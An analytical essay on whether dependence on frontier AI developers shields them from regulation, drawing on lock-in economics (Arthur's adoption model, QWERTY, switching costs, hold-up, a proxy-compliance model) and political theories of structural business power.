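# Path dependence and lock-in of AI industry power against regulation

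## The claim that dependence protects AI developers from regulation

A handful of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Businesses, public agencies and armed forces rent access to these models, and many have begun to reorganize their work around them. Some researchers and policy analysts expect this reliance to limit what governments can do when a developer causes harm. Officials may hesitate to suspend a service that offices, financial markets and military planners rely on, because doing so would hurt people who had no part in the harm.

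The claim is that officials treat an AI developer more leniently after an incident if the economy or the government depends on it. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes, or comes close to causing, serious harm, or acts outside its authorization. Adoption creates dependence, which increases the damage a sanction would do. Officials weigh that damage, and the developer gets milder terms than a less needed company would get for the same conduct. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) argues that as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life, the most visible losses from restraining it grow. Barnett thinks the risks of continuing would probably outweigh those losses, but the losses are immediate and easy to see. Because the paper deals with a general limit on training new models rather than the punishment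 of one company, separate evidence is needed to show that officials impose milder sanctions when harsher ones would do more damage.

### From adoption to a milder penalty

Dependence on AI developers begins with ordinary purchasing decisions. An agency that picks one developer's model trains its staff on it, writes software around it and tests the results. If a rival's model is better three years later, the agency may still stay, because moving would mean repeating all that work. Its *switching cost* is everything it would have to spend or lose in the move. *Lock-in* occurs when switching costs are so high that users stay with a supplier, technology or policy even though they would now choose otherwise. *Path dependence* is the broader term for a process in which early events change which later outcomes are likely or feasible. Economists have formal models of path dependence but disagree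 about how often it does real damage.

*Dependence* is the loss a user would suffer if supply stopped, after using the best available substitute, so heavy use alone does not establish it. *Substitutability* is the share of a supplier's service that others could replace within a stated time. Suppose a tax office uses one model to read a million letters a month, and rivals could take over 900,000 of them within a week. Substitutability at one week would be 90 percent, and the office would face a week of disruption and a modest backlog. But if the office first had to retest every step for accuracy and privacy, its *exit time*, the time it needs to replace the supplier and restore its work, might be a year. Its dependence would then be far greater, even though it uses the model for the same number of letters.

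A government considering a penalty has to add up such losses across all users. A *credible sanction* is one the government would still think worth imposing when the time came. A threat to shut down a service stops being credible once officials expect the harm to users to exceed the benefit of the shutdown. This is a form of *structural power*, the influence a firm has because officials fear the economic or military harm of acting against it, even if it never lobbies. *Instrumental power* comes from deliberate action such as lobbying, donations and hiring former officials.

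Developers need governments too. What each side can demand depends on its *bargaining position*, or how well it would fare without an agreement, and a developer that has lost official goodwill may fare badly. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, an essay on OpenAI's political strategy, Leicht argues that American developers need the federal government's help with data use, litigation, energy supply and permits for data centers. A government may therefore have strong leverage even over a company it cannot easily do without.

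Dependence should also protect a developer best against a suspension of service, and much less against a fine, an outside audit or a ban on training the next model, because these leave customers with the models they already use. Barnett recommends that a restraint regime let people keep running existing systems, partly because this makes the regime politically easier to adopt. However, a ban on the next model would hurt investors even if no customer noticed, because they are funding data centers on the assumption that progress will continue.

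AI developers that expect the government to rescue them after a disaster have less reason to prevent one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of liability insurance for AI, applies the economists' term "charity hazard" to this problem, which arises because governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical sector fail. The hazard requires that the risks be large enough to force an emergency response and that officials regard the industry as critical to the economy or national security. According to the study, the risks are already large enough, and the industry is increasingly likely to be regarded as critical. The rescue need not be a bailout, since the study also counts favorable loans, government contracts and publicly funded relief for victims.

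### Three channels

The economic version of the claim is that officials hesitate to regulate AI developers because customers, investors and growth depend on them. In May 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down in March as President Trump's top AI adviser, wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy." Fortune (2026) reported the remark along with his figure that AI made up 75 percent of first-quarter growth in gross domestic product (GDP). A share of growth is a poor measure of dependence because it doesn't show what users would lose if a model became unavailable. Estimates of the damage from a market fall are also milder than Sacks's remark suggests. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, starts from the standard estimate that consumers cut spending by about two cents for each dollar of lost stock wealth. A $10 trillion fall would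 then reduce consumption by about $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP, which he thinks would probably not tip an otherwise healthy economy into recession. Sacks's remark is still some evidence of structural power, which works through what officials fear, because it shows that a recent official had that fear.

Military partnerships are another way governments can come to depend on AI developers. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals about its use of AI, points to defense awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling doesn't show how much was spent, and it is weak evidence of whether any operation would fail without a given model. The awards also gave the Pentagon four suppliers, which should make each easier to drop. Its later removal of Anthropic's Claude tested how easily it could drop one.

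The remaining channel is the use of AI to build better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much Anthropic's own models speed up its research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers remain in control. If a regulator took the internal models away, development of the next ones would presumably slow, and a government afraid of falling behind a foreign rival would see that delay as a loss for itself. No outsider can offer an exact replacement, because the models are unreleased. Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted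 most of what METR found most informative.

### One firm or the whole industry

These examples mix two situations that call for different policies. If a government suspends one developer and its customers can move to another, the harm lasts about as long as the move takes. If a rule halts a service that every developer provides, customers can't get it from another developer. A country can therefore depend heavily on the industry but very little on any one developer.

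Sacks took roughly this position while in office. In November 2025 he said that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession, but he opposed bailouts for AI companies, Asianet Newsable reported. Leicht doubts that the government would refuse a bailout in a crisis, because OpenAI is tied to so many partners, lenders and foreign governments, and so closely identified with AI by the public, that its failure could bring down the rest of the industry. Leicht also sees reasons for a government to let it fall: it employs few people, others could reuse its data centers, and voters dislike AI. But officials who would refuse a bailout might still go easy on a developer after an incident, because a bailout is expensive and visible, while leniency may cost the treasury nothing and attract little notice.

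Competing AI developers may also depend on the same infrastructure. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, warned that reliance on a few hyperscale providers, the companies that run the largest data centers, could spread failures across several AI ecosystems at once. This is one person's judgment, but counting competing models would not reveal such a shared dependence. Countries other than the United States and China have even fewer options. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), those two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models. A European ministry that replaces one American developer with another can therefore still be exposed to decisions made in Washington.

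### A strong version and a weak one

The strong version of the claim is that governments become unable to act against developers, while the weak version is that they act later or more mildly than they otherwise would. Barnett draws a similar line between restraint that is "effectively impossible" and restraint that is possible but very difficult, and treats most of the near-impossible cases as non-political. For example, nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public. Barnett rates that situation almost impossible to reverse, societal dependence difficult to reverse, and company influence reversible. On this account, dependence makes it harder for governments to act but does not prevent them from acting, which supports only the weak version. The paper also treats dependence and company influence as making each other worse, and warns that nobody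 can identify a point of no return in advance.

### Reasons to doubt the claim

Competition is the most obvious reason to doubt the claim. If customers can choose among several good models, no single developer should be able to use their dependence to avoid regulation. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, argues that having another product on the market is not enough unless users can switch to it in practice. The objection therefore depends on how long switching takes. It succeeds if customers can switch in a week, but mostly fails if they need two years. Even quick switching would not reduce their dependence on the industry as a whole.

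Governments have also shown that they can compel developers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, and that informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on "super intelligence", has since said the government would probably use such controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". The episode seems inconsistent with the strong version of the claim. It is weaker evidence against the mild version, because customers had had little time to build around the restricted models, and the quick settlement could reflect dependence, a resolved problem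 or skilled negotiation. There is no published standard for such penalties, so it is hard to say what a normal one would have been.

Others expect dependence to bring more regulation, as it did for banks and utilities. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes obligations that grow with a company's systemic importance, so that none becomes too big to fail. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, notes that carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and big banks must all follow safety rules, and describes bills in Congress that would require incident reports and a working off switch. These were still proposals at the end of November 2026. Strict supervision also does not rule out later leniency. Banks were regulated before 2008, and governments still rescued many of them. The public mood after an accident could push towards either stricter rules or leniency. *From AGI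 to ASI* (2026) suggests that visible harm can make people willing to trade some progress for safety, but that economic and military competition may override that willingness.

One objection to the claim is that lobbying and ideology explain more than dependence does. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went in fifteen months from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision. The appeal to national strength is older than today's models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Fortune (2026) reported that when Sacks opposed state AI laws in January 2026, he said he worried that America "could lose the AI race". An official who holds that view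 would resist regulation even if no hospital or bank used AI. Still, this is the hardest objection to separate from the claim, because a lobbyist's best argument may be that the country cannot do without the client.

### What would count as evidence

Lenient treatment after an incident does little on its own to prove that dependence protected the developer, because officials may have judged the incident minor or lacked the legal power to do more. A better test compares developers that had similar incidents but whose users would have been harmed to very different degrees if the service had stopped. The claim gains support if officials impose later or milder terms on the developer whose users depend on it more, if their records give the loss of service as the reason, and if the leniency fades once substitutes are available. Exemptions can also be evidence, since a ban that spares the armed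 forces suggests that officials were worried about the military losing the service.

The claim loses support if a government suspends a widely used service and keeps it suspended despite the losses to users, or if developers with hardly any customers are regulated just as lightly. If regulatory terms vary with donations or party ties, whatever the level of use, that would suggest lobbying rather than dependence. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that a regulatory backlash and a bailout after a major accident exclude each other to some extent, so anyone who predicts one should expect less of the other.

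Such comparisons are scarce. There are few developers, serious incidents are recent, and officials leave almost no record of sanctions they never propose because the sanctions look too damaging. Theory can establish when the steps of the chain follow from one another, but not whether those conditions hold today. Older industries provide completed cases, but banks and nuclear plants are only loosely comparable to software services. Usage figures show what customers buy, but seldom what they would lose. A forced change of supplier gives a direct measure of exit time, but only for one customer. Developers' accounts of their own research come from companies with a stake in the answer. None of this evidence would separate fear of disruption from the influence of money or voters, so lobbying records and opinion surveys also matter.

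## Economic theory of how users become locked in to a supplier

Users can become tied to a supplier even if each of them chooses sensibly at every step. The best-known demonstration is economist Brian Arthur's model of two technologies competing for adopters. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur concluded that chance events can determine which technology an economy adopts, that the winner is not necessarily the efficient one, and that the result is hard to undo with ordinary taxes and subsidies.

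### Arthur's model of competing technologies

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version, sets out the assumptions in full. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, to replace worn-out equipment. Each chooses technology A or technology B once and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies improve with use, so the more people have chosen one, the more it is worth to the next adopter. Nobody owns either technology or controls its price, and adopters consider only what each is worth when they choose.

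Suppose one group values technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, another group values A at 8 and B at 10, and each adopter adds 1 to a technology's value for those who arrive later. The first five arrivals follow their own tastes, giving A four adopters and B one. If the sixth arrival prefers B, she compares 8 + 4 = 12 for A with 10 + 1 = 11 for B, and chooses A. Her choice widens the gap, so the next person who prefers B has even more reason to choose A, and B never gets another adopter. A lead of exactly 2 would have left her indifferent, but once either technology leads by more than 2, all later arrivals choose it and the market is locked in.

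Until then, each arrival is equally likely to move the gap between the two technologies up or down by one. If people who are indifferent keep to their own taste, it takes nine adopters on average for one side to get three ahead, and later adopters then all choose that side. The threshold depends on how fast value grows with adoption. In Arthur's published table, which Puffert's survey *Path Dependence* reproduces, value rises by 1 for every ten adopters, so the lead has to exceed 20.

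When a technology becomes more valuable as more people use it, an observer who knew everybody's tastes could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, a profile of the economist, Alfred Marshall speculated as early as 1890 that such a market would go to whichever firm got a good start. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, becomes more expensive as builders run out of good dam sites. In a market like that, adopters drift back to the less popular option, which keeps both in use.

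Neither outcome in the example is a mistake, since half the adopters prefer each technology. Arthur used different payoffs to show how everyone could lose. Technology A starts at 10 and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. After fifty adoptions, B would be worth 19 and A only 15. But the first adopter takes A because it is worth more at the start, and her choice adds to A's lead, so everyone after her takes A too. B would have been better for a large market, but nobody wants to be one of the early users who make it good. A small subsidy for B changes nothing, and one large enough to work may drive out A instead.

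How well Arthur's theory fits AI developers depends on whether a model becomes more useful to the next customer because others use it. That might happen if outside firms write add-on tools for the most popular model, or if new employees already know how to work with it. But Arthur's adopters choose only once, while a customer with a yearly contract can choose again when it ends, and a customer that sends each request to whichever model handles it best hardly makes a lasting choice. Arthur also found that two technologies can share a market when the gains from wider use level off, which would be consistent with several AI developers surviving side by side.

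The model may fit competition between AI and the methods it replaces better than competition between AI developers. As offices adopt AI, software suppliers design for it, training courses drop the manual procedure, and the people who knew that procedure retire. Offices that still do the work by hand then have less reason to continue. This would lock users in to the AI industry rather than to one developer.

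### The dispute over QWERTY

The standard example of the theory became the typewriter keyboard, whose history Paul David told in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The paper traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his machine so that its typebars would jam less often. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. The United States still had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and competing machines without typebars soon offered a more sensible layout, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Then touch typing arrived, and its first teachers taught it on Remington's keyboard. Offices bought QWERTY machines because most typists knew the layout, which gave new typists more reason to learn it.

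David attributes the lock-in to three conditions: the keyboard had to match the layout the typist had memorized, the system became cheaper to use as it spread, and a typist's training was hard to reverse. By the mid-1890s better engineering had removed the original reason for QWERTY, but it was cheap for a manufacturer to change its keys and expensive for typists to retrain. So between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY too.

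QWERTY therefore tied typists to a layout but left them free to buy from any manufacturer. Similarly, when several AI developers accept requests in the same format, a customer's software depends on that format, and the customer can switch developers with little rewriting. Prompts, the written instructions users give a model, are harder to transfer. Staff may have spent months adjusting the wording to suit one model, and the same words can produce worse results with another even if the format is identical.

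David also claimed that the industry had standardized on the "wrong system." He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak and a colleague in 1932, paid for itself within ten days. According to Puffert, *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) showed that the claims of dramatic superiority rested on dubious experiments, and cited ergonomic studies that put the Dvorak advantage at two to six percent at most. Puffert accepts their conclusion that retraining would cost more than it saved, but notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how typing schools spread the layout. He also reports a later expert estimate that QWERTY is about 10 percent less efficient.

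Kay's *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013) goes further in QWERTY's defense, finding that the layout and its foreign variants were highly efficient answers to the problems that users and engineers faced at the time. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lock-in to inferior products in laboratory experiments and found none. They place the danger "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace," as quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

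The more general reply came in Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, which separates three degrees of path dependence. An agency's choice of an AI model can illustrate them:

- First-degree: the agency picks one of two equally good models and stays with it because moving would cost something. The past shapes the present, but nobody has lost anything.
- Second-degree: the model turns out worse than its rival, but nobody could have known this when the agency chose. The agency may regret the choice, though it made no error with the information it had.
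- Third-degree: a better option was available, people knew or could have known about it, and the gain exceeded the full cost of reaching it. The agency still did not take it.

Only third-degree path dependence is a market failure. To establish it, a critic must identify a better alternative and show that it was feasible even after counting the cost of getting everyone to switch together. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the famous cases fail this test. For example, they find that the VHS videocassette format beat Sony's Betamax because its larger cassette allowed longer recordings, which buyers wanted.

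Liebowitz and Margolis also object that Arthur's adopters are implausibly shortsighted. If people can see that the market will be large, they can choose B from the outset. If B has an owner, the owner can subsidize the first users and recover the money later. This objection is particularly strong for AI because developers own their models. A developer with a better product can lower its price or pay for customers to switch, which no one could do for an unowned technology. Their remedy still requires an owner who can raise the money and adopters who trust the forecast.

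David (1997) rejected the classification in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, calling it of limited use for studying history and misleading for policy. Britain's small coal wagons show why the test can be hard to apply. Puffert cites research finding that larger wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent, yet the small ones survived until the government nationalized the railways and mines after the Second World War. Collieries owned many of the wagons, and regulation obliged the railways to carry them at set rates or pay compensation. Railways also saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. Larger wagons were better, but nobody has worked out whether they would have justified the cost of changing the rules.

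Security approvals could lock AI users in to a supplier in the same way. A defense ministry may have good reason to spend a year checking a model before letting it handle classified files. But if every replacement needs the same year-long check, the rule keeps the ministry dependent on its supplier long after the software itself has become easy to swap.

The dispute over efficiency has limited bearing on whether officials will go easy on a developer, because an agency that chose the best model with perfect foresight loses just as much from a suspension as one that chose badly. The test is more useful for judging what governments could have done beforehand. If officials knew that a second approved supplier would cost less than the disruption it was likely to prevent, their dependence on one supplier was avoidable.

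### Switching costs and hold-up

A supplier can lock in a customer without winning the whole market. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) credits Paul Klemperer with the point that switching costs give a firm market power over its existing customers. It credits Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro with an "invest then harvest" pattern, in which a firm charges low prices to attract customers and raises them once leaving has become expensive.

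Suppose a service costs any developer $1 million a year to provide, and switching developers would cost a customer $300,000. In the second year rivals offer the service for $1 million, so the current developer can charge almost $1.3 million without losing the customer. Developers competing for the original contract expect this extra $300,000, so they bid the first year's price down to $700,000. Over the two years the customer pays about $2 million, the same as it would have paid without a switching cost.

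Competition of this kind can therefore protect customers, and *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer's survey of the theory, finds that it can even be fiercer than competition between compatible products. But the survey also finds that switching costs discourage firms from trying to win one another's customers, and that firms probably make their products incompatible too often. When the customer is a public agency or a bank, the early discount goes to that customer and not to the public, even though the public's service has become harder to suspend.

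With AI, much of the $300,000 would go on rewriting prompts, retesting results, retraining staff and obtaining a new security approval. Customers who stay still bear some of these costs when the developer replaces a model, because they have to retest their prompts and learn the new model's weaknesses. Switching to a rival therefore adds less cost at that moment than at any other time. A typist who bought a newer Remington did not have to relearn how to type, because the layout stayed the same.

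Hold-up is a related danger. It arises when someone makes an investment that has little value outside one relationship, under a contract that can't cover everything that may happen later. A buyer that could choose among many sellers before the investment has to deal with one afterwards. Oliver Williamson made hold-up central to his theory of why firms sometimes own their suppliers instead of contracting with them.

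Suppose a tax office spends $2 million building an agent workflow, in which a model reads files, operates other software and acts on the results. The workflow runs only on one developer's model. The office expects $5 million in benefits and a $2 million fee to the developer, for a net gain of $1 million. Once the workflow is running, the developer asks for $4 million instead. The office can refuse and lose the $5 million, or pay and keep $1 million of it. It pays, and ends up $1 million worse off than if it had never started. An office that expected this would demand a fixed price for several years or build the workflow to run on two models.

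The developer could also press for something other than money, such as weaker audit rights. But governments can hold up developers too. A developer that builds a secure data center for one ministry has few other uses for it, and the ministry can exploit that when the contract comes up for renewal.

AI may also limit hold-up by making specialized work cheaper to redo. If an AI agent can adapt the tax office's workflow to another model for $100,000, the first developer can't charge much more than $100,000 above its rival's price, so the demand for $4 million would fail. The same applies to ordinary switching costs if the agent can do the expensive part of the move.

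### When AI writes the software

Software production is the hardest case, because AI is becoming both the product that customers want to replace and the tool they would use to replace it. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) argues that new path dependencies emerge as AI systems shape how software is made, and that control over the conditions of production becomes strategically important. In older projects, people approved and stored the requirements, code and tests. AI agents also create plans, memory records and provisional code, much of which they later overwrite. Logs of past work can guide what the agents do next.

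If the developer's service stores these records in its own format, a customer that leaves may keep the finished code but lose the working history behind it. The customer may also be unable to move a fine-tuned model, which the developer has trained further on the customer's data, if it runs only on the developer's machines. Burnat and Davidson list such models among the signs of lock-in that researchers could measure, along with tools written for one provider, prompts that work in only one format, and how often customers switch.

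Other changes in software work make switching suppliers easier. Schieferdecker describes "spec-driven development," in which people write a detailed specification and agents derive plans, code and tests from it. If the customer keeps the specification and tests in ordinary files, a different model can work from them. The customer may then depend less on a particular developer than it did with hand-written software that only a few programmers understood.

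Rewriting code is only part of the work of switching models, though. Suppose a bank needs twelve months to replace its model: five to rewrite connections to other software, three to test the new system and four to get security approval. An agent that cuts the rewriting to two weeks reduces the total to seven and a half months. Further progress in coding would save at most another two weeks. The agent that does the rewriting must also run on a model the regulator has not suspended, which matters most if the bank's staff no longer maintain code by hand.

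### How lock-in can weaken safety

The costs described so far fall on a customer that wants to leave. Lock-in may also make harm more likely while the customer stays, a possibility Burnat and Davidson modelled formally in July 2026. Their model has a vendor that sells an AI system, a deployer that uses it in its work, and a regulator that applies a fixed penalty rule. It takes as given the switching costs, the size of penalties, the strength of independent audits and a minimum standard of documentation.

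The vendor first decides how open its system will be to inspection and how much to spend on mitigation, meaning measures that make harm less likely. The deployer sees both decisions, chooses whether to adopt the system, and then chooses how closely to monitor it. Harm may then occur. Openness and monitoring make evidence more likely, and the regulator penalizes the vendor if it has evidence it can act on.

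Monitoring costs money, so the deployer does more of it when evidence would help it recover its losses. Burnat and Davidson write *δ* (delta) for the share of its losses that evidence would let the deployer recover if it could switch freely, and *s* for the switching cost. Its effective recourse is

δ / (1 + s).

If δ is 1, a switching cost of 1 leaves the deployer with effective recourse of 0.5, and a switching cost of 9 leaves it with 0.1. A threat to leave or demand compensation is less convincing from a customer that can't easily switch. The deployer therefore monitors less, and evidence becomes scarcer. The vendor expects fewer penalties and has less to gain from preventing harm, so it cuts mitigation but still provides the documentation buyers require. Burnat and Davidson call this *proxy compliance*, meaning that the vendor meets the visible standard but does less to prevent harm than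 would be best for society.

In the worked example, the probability of harm without mitigation is 0.6, the minimum standard of openness is 0.2, and most of the other values are 1.

| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
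| Easier switching and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Making it easier to switch reduces expected harm by about 27 percent. Adding the audit reduces it to zero, because the vendor now expects enough penalties to make full mitigation worthwhile. Monitoring also falls to zero, since there is no harm left to detect. The audit would have achieved this without easier switching, because its strength in the table is 1 and about 0.42 is enough at any switching cost. Without an audit, the same equations give expected harm of about 0.21 when switching costs nothing and about 0.42 as the switching cost grows without limit, so even in this example lock-in worsens an existing problem but doesn't create it.

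These numbers follow from the assumptions and are not estimates. Burnat and Davidson call the example "illustrative rather than calibrated." A switching cost of 9 doesn't represent months or dollars, and a real portability rule would not necessarily reduce harm by 27 percent. The result for audits also assumes that inspectors are independent and have real access. An audit that only checks the vendor's paperwork would add little.

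The direction of the effect is more plausible than its size, but the direction also depends on why deployers monitor. A hospital that monitors an AI system to protect patients may keep doing so even if it does not expect to recover money from the vendor. It might monitor more closely because it cannot leave the vendor. The model also has only one vendor and a single round of decisions, so it leaves out rivals offering safer products and vendors worried about their reputation.

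In Burnat and Davidson's model, lock-in weakens enforcement only by reducing the evidence. The regulator never holds back a penalty out of concern for users who need the service. The effect could be larger if dependence also gave the vendor structural power. With a switching cost of 1 and the same independent audit, the equations would give expected harm of about 0.21 instead of zero if officials imposed only 30 percent of the assumed penalty for fear of disruption, because the vendor would face a smaller penalty for what the auditors found.

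## Political theory of how dependence becomes power over regulators

Real officials worry about the people who need a service, while the regulator in Burnat and Davidson's model does not. Political scientists have studied how these worries give companies influence and why that influence sometimes fails. Most of their theories predate modern AI and concern industry, trade or energy, so they describe how dependence could protect AI developers but do not show that it does.

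### Why political choices are hard to reverse

Liebowitz and Margolis expected the owners of better technologies to correct most bad choices. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) doubts that politics has an equivalent way to correct mistakes. Nobody can patent a better regulatory agency or raise venture capital to found one, and a poor agency rarely loses its customers to a competitor. Political mistakes are therefore likely to last longer than commercial ones.

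Pierson uses "path dependence" only for processes with *increasing returns*. These processes reinforce themselves, as adoption does in Arthur's model, so early events matter more than later ones.

Public administration can work in a similar way. A new program is expensive to set up, officials get better at running it, and companies and citizens plan around it. Its founders often make it hard to abolish because they expect their opponents to win power one day. Politicians also face the political damage from changing course immediately, while the benefits may come after they have left office. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, the public pension system. Stockman had little interest in spending political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. A minister who orders an agency to prepare a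 second AI supplier faces the same problem, since the retraining costs money this year and helps only if the first supplier fails later.

Policies also create their own supporters, which political scientists call *policy feedback*. Suppose a health ministry pays hospitals less for paperwork because AI can now write discharge letters. The hospitals dismiss their typists and buy AI services. Five years later they oppose any suspension of those services, with the good argument that the ministry's payment rule left them without a fallback. Feedback can also help regulators, since a law that requires outside audits of AI models creates auditing firms that will resist its repeal.

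On this account, the effect of an incident depends heavily on its timing. A *critical juncture* is a period when several paths are open and the choice among them has lasting effects. Pierson argues that small events can be decisive during such a period, while a large event may change nothing if it comes too late. If a serious AI incident happened while the hospitals were still running trials, the ministry might simply extend them. If it happened after the typists had gone, the ministry would have to choose between a risky service and a backlog of letters.

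Governments can sometimes move a whole society onto a new path. Pierson's example is Britain's shift to the metric system, which required everyone to change at once but had fairly low switching costs. He is less confident that governments will do this when switching costs are high. By that reasoning, a government should be able to make all developers accept requests in one format, but would find it much harder to make all agencies stop using AI.

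### How technology and government sustain each other

In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) argues that industrial economies have become locked in to fossil fuels as the technology and the policies around it developed together, even where alternatives appear to save money. He calls the combination of a large technology and the institutions that govern it a *techno-institutional complex*. In his example of cars, governments build roads, which attract drivers, whose fuel taxes and registration fees fund more roads. Cement producers and motoring clubs lobby for road spending, universities train highway engineers, and people arrange their homes and jobs around driving. The cycle can continue even if none of these groups controls policy.

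Unruh also describes how electricity regulators may lose their jobs after a blackout, which gives them good reason to prefer familiar equipment to a cleaner but less proven design. AI regulators could face similar incentives if the public would blame them more for an outage at hospitals or banks than for a risk that might never materialize.

Governments usually support the system rather than a particular company. The US government sued General Motors under antitrust law while continuing to extend the road network and protect oil supplies. A government might likewise punish one AI developer severely and still buy AI services, subsidize data centers and resist any rule that would slow the whole industry. Harsh treatment of one firm is therefore weak evidence that officials are free to restrain the industry.

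How well the comparison with fossil fuels fits AI depends partly on what users would have to replace. Seto, Davis and colleagues, in *Carbon Lock-In*, attribute the unusual persistence of fossil fuels partly to large capital costs and long-lived infrastructure. Data centers and the power stations that supply them share these features to some extent. But developers replace their models often, and a data center can run a rival's model. Lock-in to AI would probably depend more on staff skills, payment rules and legal approvals than on buildings.

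The comparison may be closer on the political side. Jaakkola, van der Ploeg and Venables note in *“Big Push” Green Industrial Policy* (2023) that carbon pricing is politically difficult while the economy still relies on fossil fuels, and that long-lived green investments depend on expected future taxes rather than current ones. Similarly, customers might keep a second AI supplier ready, but only if they believed officials would go through with suspensions.

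Unruh's account is a narrative that doesn't include a formal model or measure how much each part contributes. He also accepts that the fossil fuel industries are few enough to coordinate and have substantial resources, while the people who would benefit from climate policy are spread around the world. Ordinary lobbying could therefore explain some of what he attributes to lock-in.

### Officials who anticipate what business will do

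Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977) explained why companies can influence officials without lobbying them. In a market economy, private companies decide where to invest, what to produce and whom to hire. Governments rely on those decisions for jobs and tax revenue, and voters punish governments for recessions. But governments generally can't order a company to invest, so they have to offer inducements, and they avoid measures that might discourage investment. Lindblom's 1982 article *The Market as Prison* added that this process is automatic. A company may cancel a factory because a new tax has made it unprofitable, without intending to punish anyone, but officials who foresee the cancellation may drop the tax.

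A government considering strict licenses for AI models might similarly weaken its proposal before any developer complained, because it expected developers to cancel data centers. Such anticipation is hard to detect because there is no meeting or donation to record. Pierson describes a related problem, in which increasing returns can make one side so strong that its opponents stop challenging it and the conflict is no longer visible. Critics of this idea replied that nobody could systematically test for such hidden power.

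Fear of losing investment could protect a developer that has few customers but large building plans, whereas fear of a service being suspended protects a developer that hospitals and banks use every day. Sacks's warning about halting the economy was mainly about investment and growth.

Lindblom's theory does not easily explain why business sometimes loses. The American economy relied on private investment throughout the 1960s and 1970s, yet Congress passed strict environmental and consumer laws over industry's objections, as the political scientist David Vogel pointed out. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in several countries, Pepper Culpepper argued that the outcome depends on how much voters care. Managers usually get their way on issues that few voters follow, because expertise and access matter most there. When an issue becomes *salient*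 (many voters know and care about it), politicians gain more from opposing business, and managers lose more often.

Culpepper and Raphael Reinke later compared the British and American bank rescues of 2008, in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (2014). The large American banks could not defy their regulators, because their future income depended on the American market. HSBC earned most of its revenue outside Britain, so it could refuse public capital. Its refusal defeated the British government's preferred plan to recapitalize the whole industry.

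A company's power over a government depends on what both the company and the country would lose if the company left. An American AI developer that earns 1 percent of its revenue in a small European country could plausibly threaten to withdraw. The same developer would find it much harder to leave the United States if most of its staff, data centers and customers were there. The two governments could therefore have very different bargaining positions even if they depended equally on its models.

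Albert Hirschman had found a similar imbalance in trade between countries. Trade can benefit both sides and still give power to the side that would lose less if it stopped. His 1945 book, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, examined Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbors. Germany's power came from its ability to interrupt that trade, and it was greatest over partners that could not easily find other buyers and suppliers. Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, credits Hirschman with the idea that a large state can steer commerce toward smaller partners and then exploit their dependence.

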